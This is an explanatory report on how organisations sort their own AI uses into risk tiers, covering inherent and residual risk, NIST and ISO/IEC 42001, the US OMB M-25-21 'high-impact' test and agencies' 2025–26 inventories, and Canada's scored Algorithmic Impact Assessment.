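# Risk tiers for an organisation's own uses of AI, compared with AI developers' published safety frameworks

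## What a risk tier is and how an organisation assigns one

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for many purposes often sort those uses into risk tiers. A risk tier is a group of uses that the organisation judges to be similarly risky and puts under the same rules, with stricter rules for riskier tiers. A hospital might let any employee reword an email with a chatbot, but require months of testing before the same chatbot advises a nurse on a dose. The companies that build the most capable AI models also publish tiers, in documents called frontier safety frameworks, but they sort models by what each model can do.

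An organisation sorts its AI use cases into risk tiers. A use case is one particular use of AI for a stated purpose, such as screening job applications. Because the purpose is part of the definition, an organisation that uses one language model to summarise both meetings and job applications has two use cases, probably in different tiers. Its use-case framework consists of its rules for sorting use cases and the requirements for each tier. A threshold is the rule, score or test result that moves a use case from one tier to the next. A control is a measure that reduces or monitors a risk, such as testing, human review, logging or a right of appeal.

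*Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. Risk managers usually estimate it twice, first without controls (inherent risk) and then with them (residual risk). For example, if an AI summary leaves out an applicant's nursing licence, a recruiter who sees only the summary will reject the applicant. That possibility is part of the inherent risk. If the recruiter must open the full application before rejecting anyone, they will catch most such errors, and the chance of missing the rest is the residual risk.

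An organisation has to choose whether to base the tier on inherent or residual risk. If it uses residual risk, a team can promise a human check, get a lower tier as a result, and so avoid the review that would have found out whether anyone does the checking. A note to the definition of a control in the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), says that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Using inherent risk prevents teams from avoiding review this way, but gives them less reason to add safeguards, since a careful design lands in the same tier as a careless one. One workable arrangement is to base the tier on inherent risk and use residual risk to decide whether the use goes ahead.

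### Why organisations tier at all

Full reviews take a lot of staff time. For example, an organisation with 400 AI use cases would need 16,000 hours to give each one a 40-hour review, which is nine to ten people working all year. If a half-hour screening of every use picked out 20 that needed the full review, the total would fall to 1,000 hours.

Tiers are useful because a single uniform review would be too long or too short for most of an organisation's AI uses. Forty hours is excessive for a tool that summarises meetings, but half an hour is far too little for one that helps decide who receives a disability benefit, because nobody can find out in that time whether the tool treats some claimants worse than others. *Implement Risk-Based AI Governance Processes*, a guide from the New Zealand non-profit AI Forum NZ, makes the same case for tiers, warning that without a structured approach,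 teams may over-govern lower-risk systems or miss hidden risks in higher-impact ones.

Tiering makes a great deal depend on the first half hour, when someone fills in the form that sets the tier. Reviewers will probably notice if a use is wrongly placed in the top tier, because it gets a thorough review, but a use wrongly placed in the bottom tier gets almost no further attention, so the mistake can last for years. The person who fills in the form is often the one who wants the tool, and so may have an incentive to understate the risk.

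### One request, from first entry to reclassification

A hypothetical company's recruitment team wants a language model to summarise each job application in half a page. Recruiters would read the summaries and decide whom to interview.

The request first needs an entry in the inventory, the organisation's list of its AI use cases with their tiers. The Australian National AI Centre's *AI register template* (2026) recommends fields including an accountable owner, the system's purpose, intended uses, known limitations, data sources and the people it affects. The Centre also wants the register to cover AI features inside common software packages, which matters here because the company's recruitment software may have gained a "summarise" button in its last update without anyone asking for one. The Centre has staff log a system once the organisation has approved it. Logging it when it is requested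 seems better, since the company then also has a record of what it refused and why.

The organisation next screens the request with a short set of questions to decide how much further attention it needs. The National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026) is a good example, with seven yes-or-no questions that precede a full risk assessment but do not replace it. The table gives plausible answers for the recruitment request and, for contrast, for a tool that uses the same general-purpose model to summarise internal meetings.

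| Question, in short | Job applications | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Does it handle personal, sensitive or confidential information? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it deal directly with end users, with much freedom and little oversight? | No | No |
| Does it act autonomously at scale, or would people struggle to intervene? | No | No |
| Does it make or support decisions affecting vulnerable or underrepresented people? | Yes | No |
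| Does it operate in a regulated area, or can it have legal effects on individuals? | Yes | No |
| Would harm from a wrong decision be hard to contest or reverse? | Yes | No |
| Is it a general-purpose system, or easy to adapt beyond its intended use? | Yes | Yes |

Under the Centre's rule, a single "yes" flags a use for possible extra oversight, and the team should then consult senior leaders or a governance committee before planning in detail. The recruitment tool gets five "yes" answers and the meeting summariser gets two, so both are flagged. Flagging the summariser is a problem because the Centre wants to keep less important uses from overwhelming the governance process. Even the Centre's own example of a minor use, a chatbot that takes restaurant bookings, would presumably get a "yes" to the first question because it would handle customers' names and phone numbers. Taken literally,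 the seven questions flag nearly everything an office would do with a modern language model. The Centre invites organisations to adjust the questions, and most would need to do so.

The organisation then assigns the use to a tier. The Centre's register has three possible screening results, "Normal", "Elevated" and "Unacceptable", but the seven questions contain no rule for telling "Elevated" from "Unacceptable", so somebody has to judge. Suppose the invented company has three tiers of its own and a rule that any use affecting whether a person gets a job goes in the top one. That rule covers a model that only summarises applications, because a recruiter with 300 applications and 300 summaries will decide on what the summaries contain. The recruitment team will object that a human decides, but the objection is weak for the same reason, which is also why the Centre's fourth question covers systems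 that "make or support" decisions.

The tier then determines the controls. For its top tier, the company might require a test on past applications to check whether the summaries omit more from some groups' applications than from others'. It might also log every summary, let applicants ask a person to look again, and require recruiters to open the original application before rejecting anyone. The meeting summariser, in the bottom tier, needs only an inventory entry and a reminder to check the minutes.

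Approval should come from someone other than the team that wants the tool. A committee compares the residual risk with what the company is willing to bear and can approve, refuse or send the request back. The outcomes in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) include an explicit decision on whether a system achieves its purpose and should proceed. NIST also wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers.

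After launch, the company monitors the tool. It samples summaries against the originals, counts complaints, and checks whether recruiters still open the full applications. Suppose the logs show after six months that recruiters have mostly stopped opening them. The software hasn't changed, but the main control is gone, so the residual risk has risen back towards the inherent risk. The company has to restore the control or withdraw the approval.

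An organisation reclassifies a use of AI when the use itself changes. If the team starts asking the model to rank applicants and hide the bottom half, that is a new use case, even if the model, data and supplier stay the same. This kind of change can do more damage in a bottom-tier use. A manager who starts asking the meeting summariser which employees contributed least is using a clerical tool to appraise staff, and no one will reclassify it unless the framework requires the owner to report changes of purpose.

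### Four ways to draw a threshold

The invented company used a flat rule about jobs. Organisations draw thresholds in four main ways, and the recruitment team would have to answer a different question under each.

- A yes-or-no legal test: does an employer use the system to select among job applicants? If so, it is high-risk. The EU AI Act works largely this way, from a list of named uses.
- A point score: two points for personal data, three for a decision about someone's livelihood, and so on, with six or more points putting the use in the upper tier.
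- A likelihood-and-consequence grid: a "likely" error with "major" consequences falls in the cell marked high.
- A test of what the model can do: a model moves up a tier if, in testing, it gives a novice substantial help towards making a biological weapon. Frontier safety frameworks rely on tests of this kind.

A legal test is quick, and an outsider can check the answer, but it turns arguments about risk into arguments about wording, such as whether summarising an application counts as evaluating it. A point score takes more into account, but someone has to choose the weights, and a team one point over the threshold has an incentive to revise its answers. Scores also let several minor concerns outweigh one serious one. If the company counted the "yes" answers in the table above and set the threshold at three, it would separate the two summarisers, but it would not flag a tool whose only "yes"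 was that its mistakes are irreversible.

The grid looks the most quantitative of the four. In the UK Central Digital and Data Office's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, a team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact, then multiplies:

$$\text{risk score} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{impact}$$

A likelihood of 1 means a probability under 5%, and a likelihood of 5 means one over 80%. On the financial scale, an impact of 1 is a loss below £10,000, and an impact of 5 is a loss above £1 million. Suppose there is a 60% chance that at least one qualified applicant loses an interview during a hiring round because of a bad summary from the recruitment tool (likelihood 4), with moderate impact (3). The inherent score is 4 × 3 = 12. If recruiters reliably read the originals and the chance falls to 15% (likelihood 2), the residual score is 6. Whether 6 is acceptable depends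 on the organisation's risk appetite, which is the amount of risk it is willing to take on. Under the toolkit's guidance, the board signs off the risk appetite.

Multiplying the scores gives a crude measure of risk, because the scores are ranks and the quantities behind them grow much faster than the ranks do. A 4% chance of losing £2 million (1 × 5) and a 90% chance of losing £5,000 (5 × 1) both score 5, though the expected losses are £80,000 and £4,500. The impact scale can also miss harm to people. Its indicators for members of the public include delays, costs and the rise in complaints, but an applicant who never learns why the company rejected her does not complain. The toolkit lists equity and fairness among the impacts that are hard to quantify, and for those a team consults experts and stakeholders and settles on a sensible number, so the most important input to the grid for a hiring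 tool is a judgement.

A capability test measures a property of the model that stays the same wherever people use it. It is therefore of little help to the recruitment team, because a model that cannot build anything dangerous can still leave out an applicant's nursing licence.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

Many use-case frameworks draw on two general documents, neither of which supplies the tiers. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary and covers every sector and kind of use. Its core lists outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation that follows it keeps an inventory of its AI systems, decides how much risk management each one needs, records the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, documents residual risk and monitors systems after launch. NIST says deployment should stop where risk is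 unacceptable, for instance where severe harm is already occurring, but otherwise the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, and outside bodies can certify a company against it. It requires an organisation to set its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assess and treat its risks, assess the effects of its systems on individuals and societies, and justify each control it includes or leaves out. An annex lists reference controls, which the organisation may cut or extend. Two certified companies could therefore put the same hiring tool in different tiers and both conform to the standard.

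NIST's framework is more likely to change soon than ISO/IEC 42001. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists it as under revision. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those edits would not add any tiers. NIST has also supplemented the framework with a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure in April 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 is still in its first edition, from December 2023. The European standards body CEN adopted it unchanged in March 2026 and gave its national members until September to do the same.

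### Frameworks for uses and frameworks for models

A use-case framework starts from the purpose of a use and the people it affects. The model is one factor among several, often a minor one. In guidance for its examiners, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, suggests classifying a bank's AI by the consequences of failure, how much agency the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. On this view, a simple rules-based program with authority to start payments could pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

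A frontier safety framework instead starts from what a model would enable someone to do, and the developer sets its safeguards accordingly. The developer cannot list the model's purposes in advance because customers will invent them after release. NIST notes that developers often do not know how others may use a system, and that deployers, the organisations that put it to use, may not recognise that their particular use carries risks the developer never considered. For example, the recruitment team's supplier may have tested at length whether its model helps with cyberattacks without ever testing it on a job application.

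## United States federal agencies: one legal test for high-impact AI

US federal agencies sort their AI use cases with a yes-or-no legal test. If a use meets the test, it is "high-impact AI", and the agency must carry out seven minimum practices or stop using the tool. All seven are optional for every other use. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, issued the test in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum usually known by its number, M-25-21. It gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply.

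The memorandum covers most of the executive branch. It leaves out AI inside national security systems, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow the minimum practices. It covers research only if the agency intends to turn it into a tool for its own use.

### The test and the list of presumed uses

AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on one of six interests. Vought lists these as civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure and public safety; and strategic assets, including classified information.

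It is usually easy to tell whether a decision has a significant effect, as refusing someone asylum clearly does. "Principal basis" is harder to judge because OMB did not say how much an output has to contribute. The word "a" in "a principal basis" means a decision can have more than one. If a caseworker stops a benefit because of both a missing payslip and a high fraud score from a model, both are plausibly principal bases. If she saw the score but would have stopped the payment over the payslip alone, the score may not be one. An outsider reading the file would struggle to tell which case applied.

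OMB also listed fifteen categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include patient diagnosis, crime forecasting, face matching by police, risk assessments of asylum seekers, eligibility for benefits and loans, detection of fraud against government services, and decisions about hiring, pay and dismissal in federal jobs. Read literally, the list covers only AI that already "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, so an official would have to decide that question, the harder half of the test, before knowing whether the presumption applied. In practice, agencies first put a use in a listed category and then argue about whether the AI is a "principal basis".

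To rebut the presumption, an official writes down why the use doesn't meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, a post that every agency must fill. The chief AI officer can overturn the finding at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of the finding and the reason for it. The most useful ground for such a finding is in a footnote, which says that AI can form part of a decision process in a listed category without its output being a principal basis for the decision. But Vought also wrote that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action". Because a person's sign-off isn't enough to keep a use out of the upper tier, the agency has to show that the person's decision rests on something other than the AI's output.

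### The seven practices

For each high-impact use, the agency must:

1. Test the tool before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions. If the vendor won't share the code or model, the agency can query the service and study its answers.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the costs, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
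3. Monitor the tool for harm and for changes in how staff use it.
4. Train the people who operate it, on that particular system.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
7. Take feedback from users and the public, where appropriate.

The seven practices require an agency to find out how well its tool works and a named official to approve its use, but they leave the acceptable error rate to that official. A face-matching system with a 2% error rate and one with a 10% error rate could both satisfy all seven, provided that somebody tested them, recorded the results and signed the approval.

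If a high-impact use did not comply by the deadline, the agency had to "safely discontinue" it.

### Findings, pilots and waivers

An agency that is short of time has three lawful ways to keep a tool running without all seven practices. First, it can determine that the use isn't high-impact. Second, it can run the tool as a pilot, which is exempt if its scale and duration are limited, the chief AI officer certifies it and the agency tracks it centrally. To qualify, the agency must also let people opt in and out when possible and still apply the practices where practicable. Third, the chief AI officer can waive particular practices for a particular system.

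Waivers take the most work. Vought requires a written risk assessment showing that compliance would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The chief AI officer must make the decision personally, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. A use with a waiver stays in the upper tier, and any practice the waiver doesn't cover still applies.

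A finding that the use isn't high-impact needs only a written explanation from "an appropriate agency official", and it exempts the use from all seven practices at once. Because such a finding is easier to make than a waiver, one would expect many findings and few waivers, and the record shows this pattern.

### What survived from the Biden memorandum

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration issued in March 2024. M-24-10 had two overlapping categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, and gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices or stop using the AI. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compared the two texts and were struck mainly by how much the new administration had kept. Both memoranda define AI in the same way and include chief AI officers, a public inventory, a list of presumed uses, minimum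 practices and a duty to stop when an agency can't meet those practices. M-24-10 already used the phrase "a principal basis".

Agencies, however, no longer have to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, or let people opt out of such decisions. The words "equity" and "bias" no longer appear, and the duty to reduce disparities now covers only discrimination that is already unlawful. Election systems and nearly all education uses, including eligibility for student aid, are no longer on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact.

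To explain why the rest survived, Friedler and Selbst point to two statutes that required OMB to write guidance of this kind, and to an order from the first Trump administration that neither president rescinded. They argue more broadly that any large organisation needs what they call an "intermediate instrument", a document specific enough for staff to follow and general enough to cover both a detector of invasive bullfrogs and an assessment of veterans' suicide risk. Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire for the same purpose. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum and so has some stake in its legacy, but anyone can check the comparison against the two texts.

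The argument also helps explain why OMB wrote the procedure but left agencies to classify their own uses of AI. OMB's one technical office could never review thousands of uses. An agency that wants to use a tool therefore also decides whether the tool falls in the tier that would delay its use.

### The 2025 inventory

Agencies publish their use cases once a year, and OMB combines the lists. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, the combined 2025 inventory listed 3,611 use cases, of which 445 (about 12%) were high-impact. The inventory omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it includes pilots, planned uses and retired tools.

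Published growth figures for the same inventory differ widely. Government Executive reports a 105% increase over 2024, from 1,757 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank analysis, reports a 69% increase, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. The higher 2024 total looks right, because Brookings also counts 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses that year and gives their share as 16.5%, which implies a total of about 2,130. The figure of 1,757 is probably an earlier or less complete count.

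Even the 69% increase in reported uses overstates how much more AI the government was using. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, but a NASA spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop that the agency's actual use of AI had not changed much and that it had started listing research projects it used to leave out (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA in either year, reported uses grew by about 50%.

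The share of uses in the upper tier varies far more between agencies than their missions would suggest. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* gives the percentages for the first three departments in the table, and the approximate counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
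| Justice | 314 | about 113 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | about 240 | about 55 | 23% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | under 1% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | under 1% |

Veterans Affairs alone accounts for nearly half of all high-impact uses. Take it out and the government-wide share drops from 12% to 7%.

NASA's figure is plausible because most of its entries are research, and an algorithm that sorts telescope images, for example, doesn't make decisions about people. The figure for Health and Human Services is much less plausible. Veterans Affairs, which also runs health services, puts more than half of its uses in the upper tier. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies AI at Brookings, told FedScoop that the health department practically had a high-impact category "built for them", because the definition explicitly includes human health and safety. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

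The department does give reasons for some of its entries. Its refugee office uses a Palantir system to extract facts about parents from the notices that border officers send when they separate a child from a parent. The department labelled this use safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025 it found that the tool was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and that the output was not a principal basis for any decision. This argument is reasonable, because staff can check an extracted name against the notice. But they may never learn about a fact the system failed to extract, and such a fact could matter a great deal for a separated child.

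Another entry is harder to defend. The department plans to have generative AI read scholarship essays from future nurses and clinicians and "do the first cut at scoring". FedScoop found that the department had not marked this as a presumed high-impact use, perhaps because M-25-21 no longer lists education uses such as student aid. But the memo's definition of high-impact AI still covers access to education, and a first cut at scoring seems very likely to influence who gets the money.

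### Reclassification

Across the government, agencies filed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, roughly one for every four that kept the label. Brookings tried to measure how many uses had changed risk status since 2024 by matching entries on agency and name. Of the matched uses that carried a risk label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. Eight matched uses moved up. For more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI did not form the principal basis for a decision.

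Agencies kept about 85% of the matched labels after the president and the definition changed, which supports Friedler and Selbst's view that the system remained intact. It also means mass relabelling doesn't explain most of the low shares. Health and Human Services, for example, had only four labelled uses in 2024, when it already had more AI use cases than any other agency.

The downgrades still matter because some are in policing and because the agencies relied on the term "principal basis", which Wirtschafter told FedScoop was "extremely narrow as a definition". Friedler's more practical objection is that most risky systems pass information to a human who then decides, and it "can be really hard to tell" whether that information was a principal basis for the decision. She would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is easier to answer, but it would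 cover many more uses, including a caseworker's use of a grammar checker on a denial letter. OMB would then need another way to keep trivial uses out of the upper tier.

### What agencies did at the deadline

When the 3 April 2026 deadline arrived, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet it. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the responses ranged from reported full compliance to no reply.

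Veterans Affairs had the most work to do and reported completing it. It filled in the nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It also retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the practices don't yet apply. The Labor Department told reporters that it had paused or discontinued anything that didn't meet the requirements, and it listed a single high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents. The State Department retired one high-impact pilot.

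Other agencies' statements didn't match their own inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed an unfinished monitoring plan and no completed independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use had not met all the requirements either. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update.

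A Brookings analysis published twelve days after the deadline found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. If a field is empty, the agency may have skipped the test or run it without publishing the result, and nobody outside the agency can tell which.

A few agencies changed the labels on some of their AI uses. The Energy Department had listed only two deployed uses as high-impact, the Microsoft products Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In April it relabelled both as not high-impact, so the seven practices no longer applied to them. The department did not answer FedScoop's request for comment.

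The new label may well be correct, and the original could have been overcautious, because an office assistant that drafts emails and summarises documents is not a principal basis for any particular decision. But the test applies to uses, and "Copilot for Microsoft 365" is a product. If a manager at the laboratory asks Copilot to compare two job candidates, that is a separate use in a category presumed to be high-impact, and a single entry for the whole product won't show it. M-25-21 treats a major change of purpose as a "significant modification" that calls for reassessment, but someone has to notice the change first.

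FedScoop found only one waiver in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The chief AI officer had waived the independent review, although the laboratory didn't need a waiver because it classed the tool as not high-impact.

Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that Customs and Border Protection had previously listed its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool as high-impact and filled in the risk-management fields. In the update, the agency marked the tool as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, gave no reason, and erased the fields. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, said the agency had "done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it". M-25-21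 requires a public justification for every such finding, so omitting the reason is a breach on its face, even if the downgrade was justified.

The department did explain its decision in another case. It downgraded its use of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers search when they screen visa applications, and wrote that the tool serves as an advanced search function and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any decision. That explanation is at least specific enough to dispute. The tool uses facial recognition to detect fraud, and it seems that a false match could lead to a refusal.

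The Transportation Security Administration relabelled one screening tool, Answer Engine, as high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked the appeals process as not applicable. Bowman welcomed the change as evidence that reclassification can work, but pointed out that a wrong result could stop someone from travelling or lead to their detention.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement used other ways out of the requirements. It moved a licence-plate tool that had been operating since September 2025 back to pilot status and removed the safeguard entries, all of which had read "in-progress". Returning a tool to pilot status can be legitimate if the agency cuts its scale and sets an end date, but the inventory gave no sign of either. The agency also retired two high-impact tools: Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond, and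 a résumé screener only months old. FedScoop had no explanation from the department for either retirement, so it isn't clear whether the rules caused them.

If Homeland Security's high-impact tools lacked the seven practices in April, the department should have switched them off until July. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, asked what happened in those months, and the department did not respond.

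### "Principal basis" in federal hiring

The fullest official reading of the test so far is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). It covers hiring, the same kind of use as the invented company's application summaries. Kupor wrote it on 27 August as director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. He treated M-25-21 as the controlling text, and said that OPM had consulted OMB but that the views were OPM's own.

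OPM wanted agencies to use more AI. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, its chief information officer, Starr, complained that agencies were "overly cautious" and tended to assume that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr added that a personnel officer who tries a new tool takes the blame if it goes wrong, while others get the benefits.

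Kupor examined seven common uses, from drafting job advertisements to ranking candidates, and concluded that none of them is typically high-impact if the agency meets certain conditions. He reasoned that when an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the official's review justifies the decision, not the AI's output. He added that human oversight doesn't exempt a use "by itself", and that an agency has to look at what "in fact supplies the justification".

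For résumé screening, the AI may find and summarise the relevant parts of an application, but an official must review the whole package, decide on that basis, and be able to reach the same result from the source documents alone. For scoring and ranking, every score must be traceable to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers so that an official can confirm it. The use is high-impact, and all seven practices apply, if officials in practice "ratify AI outputs" without looking at the record, or if an official's written reason for rejecting someone only repeats the AI's.

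This reading is sensible on paper, and stricter than the two-sentence justifications in many inventories. Anex-Ries, quoted in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), called the guidance generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still fall outside the upper tier. He found the treatment of applicant evaluation the most striking example, since a summary and a recommendation will obviously influence who gets the job.

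Meeting the conditions also takes a lot of time. Suppose an official has 300 applications and needs ten minutes to read each one properly, or 50 hours in total. Reading only the AI's summaries, at one minute each, would take five hours. To keep the use out of the upper tier, the official has to review all 300 applications, which would use up most of the 45 hours saved. A tool that highlights the relevant lines, as in Starr's example, would still save some time by making a full reading quicker. But the more time the tool saves, the less likely it is that the official really reviewed the record, which weakens the case for the lower tier.

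Under OPM's reading, the tier also depends on a control, the official's independent review, so the agency is classifying by residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are applied. That review can lapse later, as it did with the recruitment team's summaries. Once a use is downgraded, M-25-21 no longer requires monitoring or an independent reviewer, the two practices most likely to reveal that officials had stopped opening the files.

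Kupor restored some of these safeguards. He made quality checks on samples of the AI's output a condition for résumé screening, told agencies to keep every hiring action auditable, and supplied template wording that commits an agency to revisit its finding if audits show that the review is "not functioning as documented". An agency that did all of this would already be close to meeting several of the seven practices. The main benefit of the lower label may then be skipping the impact assessment and the signature of someone who accepts the risk.

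### A disagreement at the Small Business Administration

In most of these cases, nobody outside the agency has tested its classification. One exception came in September 2026, when the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) published an advisory on the agency's use of AI. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes a pilot that looks for fraud in pandemic relief loans. The inspector general believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact, but SBA managers said it did not, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

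The inspector general has the stronger argument. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes both loans and the detection of fraud against government services, so the SBA would need a written finding to rebut the presumption. The managers' best reply would be that a flag only starts an investigation, and that the investigators' findings then justify any action. That reply works for a borrower whom the agency eventually takes to court, but it is weaker if a flag alone can freeze a loan or put a small business through months of questions, because the flag is then the only reason for something that significantly affects the owner.

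The SBA might also have claimed the exemption for pilots, but that exemption requires central tracking, and FedScoop reports that the project was missing from the agency's inventory. The SBA had reported no high-impact uses, but it had no process for identifying them, so managers had no procedure to support their view, given to an auditor, that the pilot didn't qualify. The agency also had not convened its AI governance board, and it posted its first public inventory only in March 2026. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to build a process for identifying high-impact uses.

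To form a view, the inspector general needed only the definition, the list and a description of what the tool did, not technical access to the model. If agencies published a full description of the workflow with every finding, outside readers could assess each of the 110 downgraded uses in the same way.

### Review depends on staff

Both the hiring memorandum and most of the downgrades assume that an official has time to review the AI's work. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and only in an agency with strong risk management and continuous monitoring of its networks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to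 cuts*). Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued instead for keeping people in the loop.

Rojas was speaking as a security official about software agents on his department's systems, not about decisions on loans or job applications, and other departments may have more staff to spare. Still, an agency that lacks the staff to review AI output can't honestly rely on human review to keep a use out of the upper tier. Under Kupor's own reading, such a use becomes high-impact, and the agency then has to find staff for the testing, monitoring, appeals and human oversight that the upper tier requires.

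## Canada's federal government: a questionnaire that produces a score

Canadian federal departments sort their automated systems into four risk tiers, called impact levels, by filling in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Each answer carries points, and the total determines the level. Departments have to complete it under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an internal government rule that has applied to all new systems since April 2020. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets administrative rules for the rest of the government, maintains the questionnaire.

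The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes these as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A US agency can keep a tool out of the upper tier by showing that a person supplies the real justification for each decision. A Canadian agency would still have to complete the questionnaire for such a tool, because the directive defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, but the person's role would affect the score.

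The assistant deputy minister who runs the programme is normally responsible for the answers, so the people who want the tool also classify it, as in the United States. They complete the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and publish the final version.

### Points and levels

In the May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the risk questions produce a "raw impact score" and a separate set of questions produces a mitigation score.

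| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, groups served, legal authority) | 10 | 22 |
| System (capabilities, who built it, who is accountable) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (whether staff can explain it, whether it keeps learning) | 9 | 15 |
| Decision (the type of decision) | 1 | 8 |
| Impact (effects on rights, health, income; how long they last) | 20 | 52 |
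| Data (personal information, sources, security) | 16 | 55 |
| All risk questions | 65 | 169 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation (data quality, fair procedure, privacy) | 37 | 67 |
| All mitigation questions | 41 | 77 |

The level depends on the score as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26 to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75% is Level III (high) and 76% or more is Level IV (very high).

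*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a set of interviews for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, reports that Secretariat staff set the points for each question by judging how much it matters relative to the others. Oddly, the data questions carry slightly more points than the questions about what happens to people. A system with the maximum points for both decision and impact, and none elsewhere, would score only 60 points (36%) and land in Level II. A system with the maximum in every area except data would score 114 points (67%) and could not reach Level IV.

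These extreme cases are unlikely, because real systems with grave effects on people nearly always use personal information and so score points for data too. But each level has a description as well as a percentage range, and the two may not match. The directive describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible and perpetual effects, yet a department could choose "irreversible" and "perpetual" in the questionnaire and still be assigned Level II.

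### What each level requires

The government amended the directive in June 2025. The table below follows the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for those amendments, so the adopted wording may differ.

| Control | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
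| Notice to clients | Plain-language notice | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus a pointer to the published explanation | As Level III |
| Explanation | General account on a website | Also individual reasons when the client loses out | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
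| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

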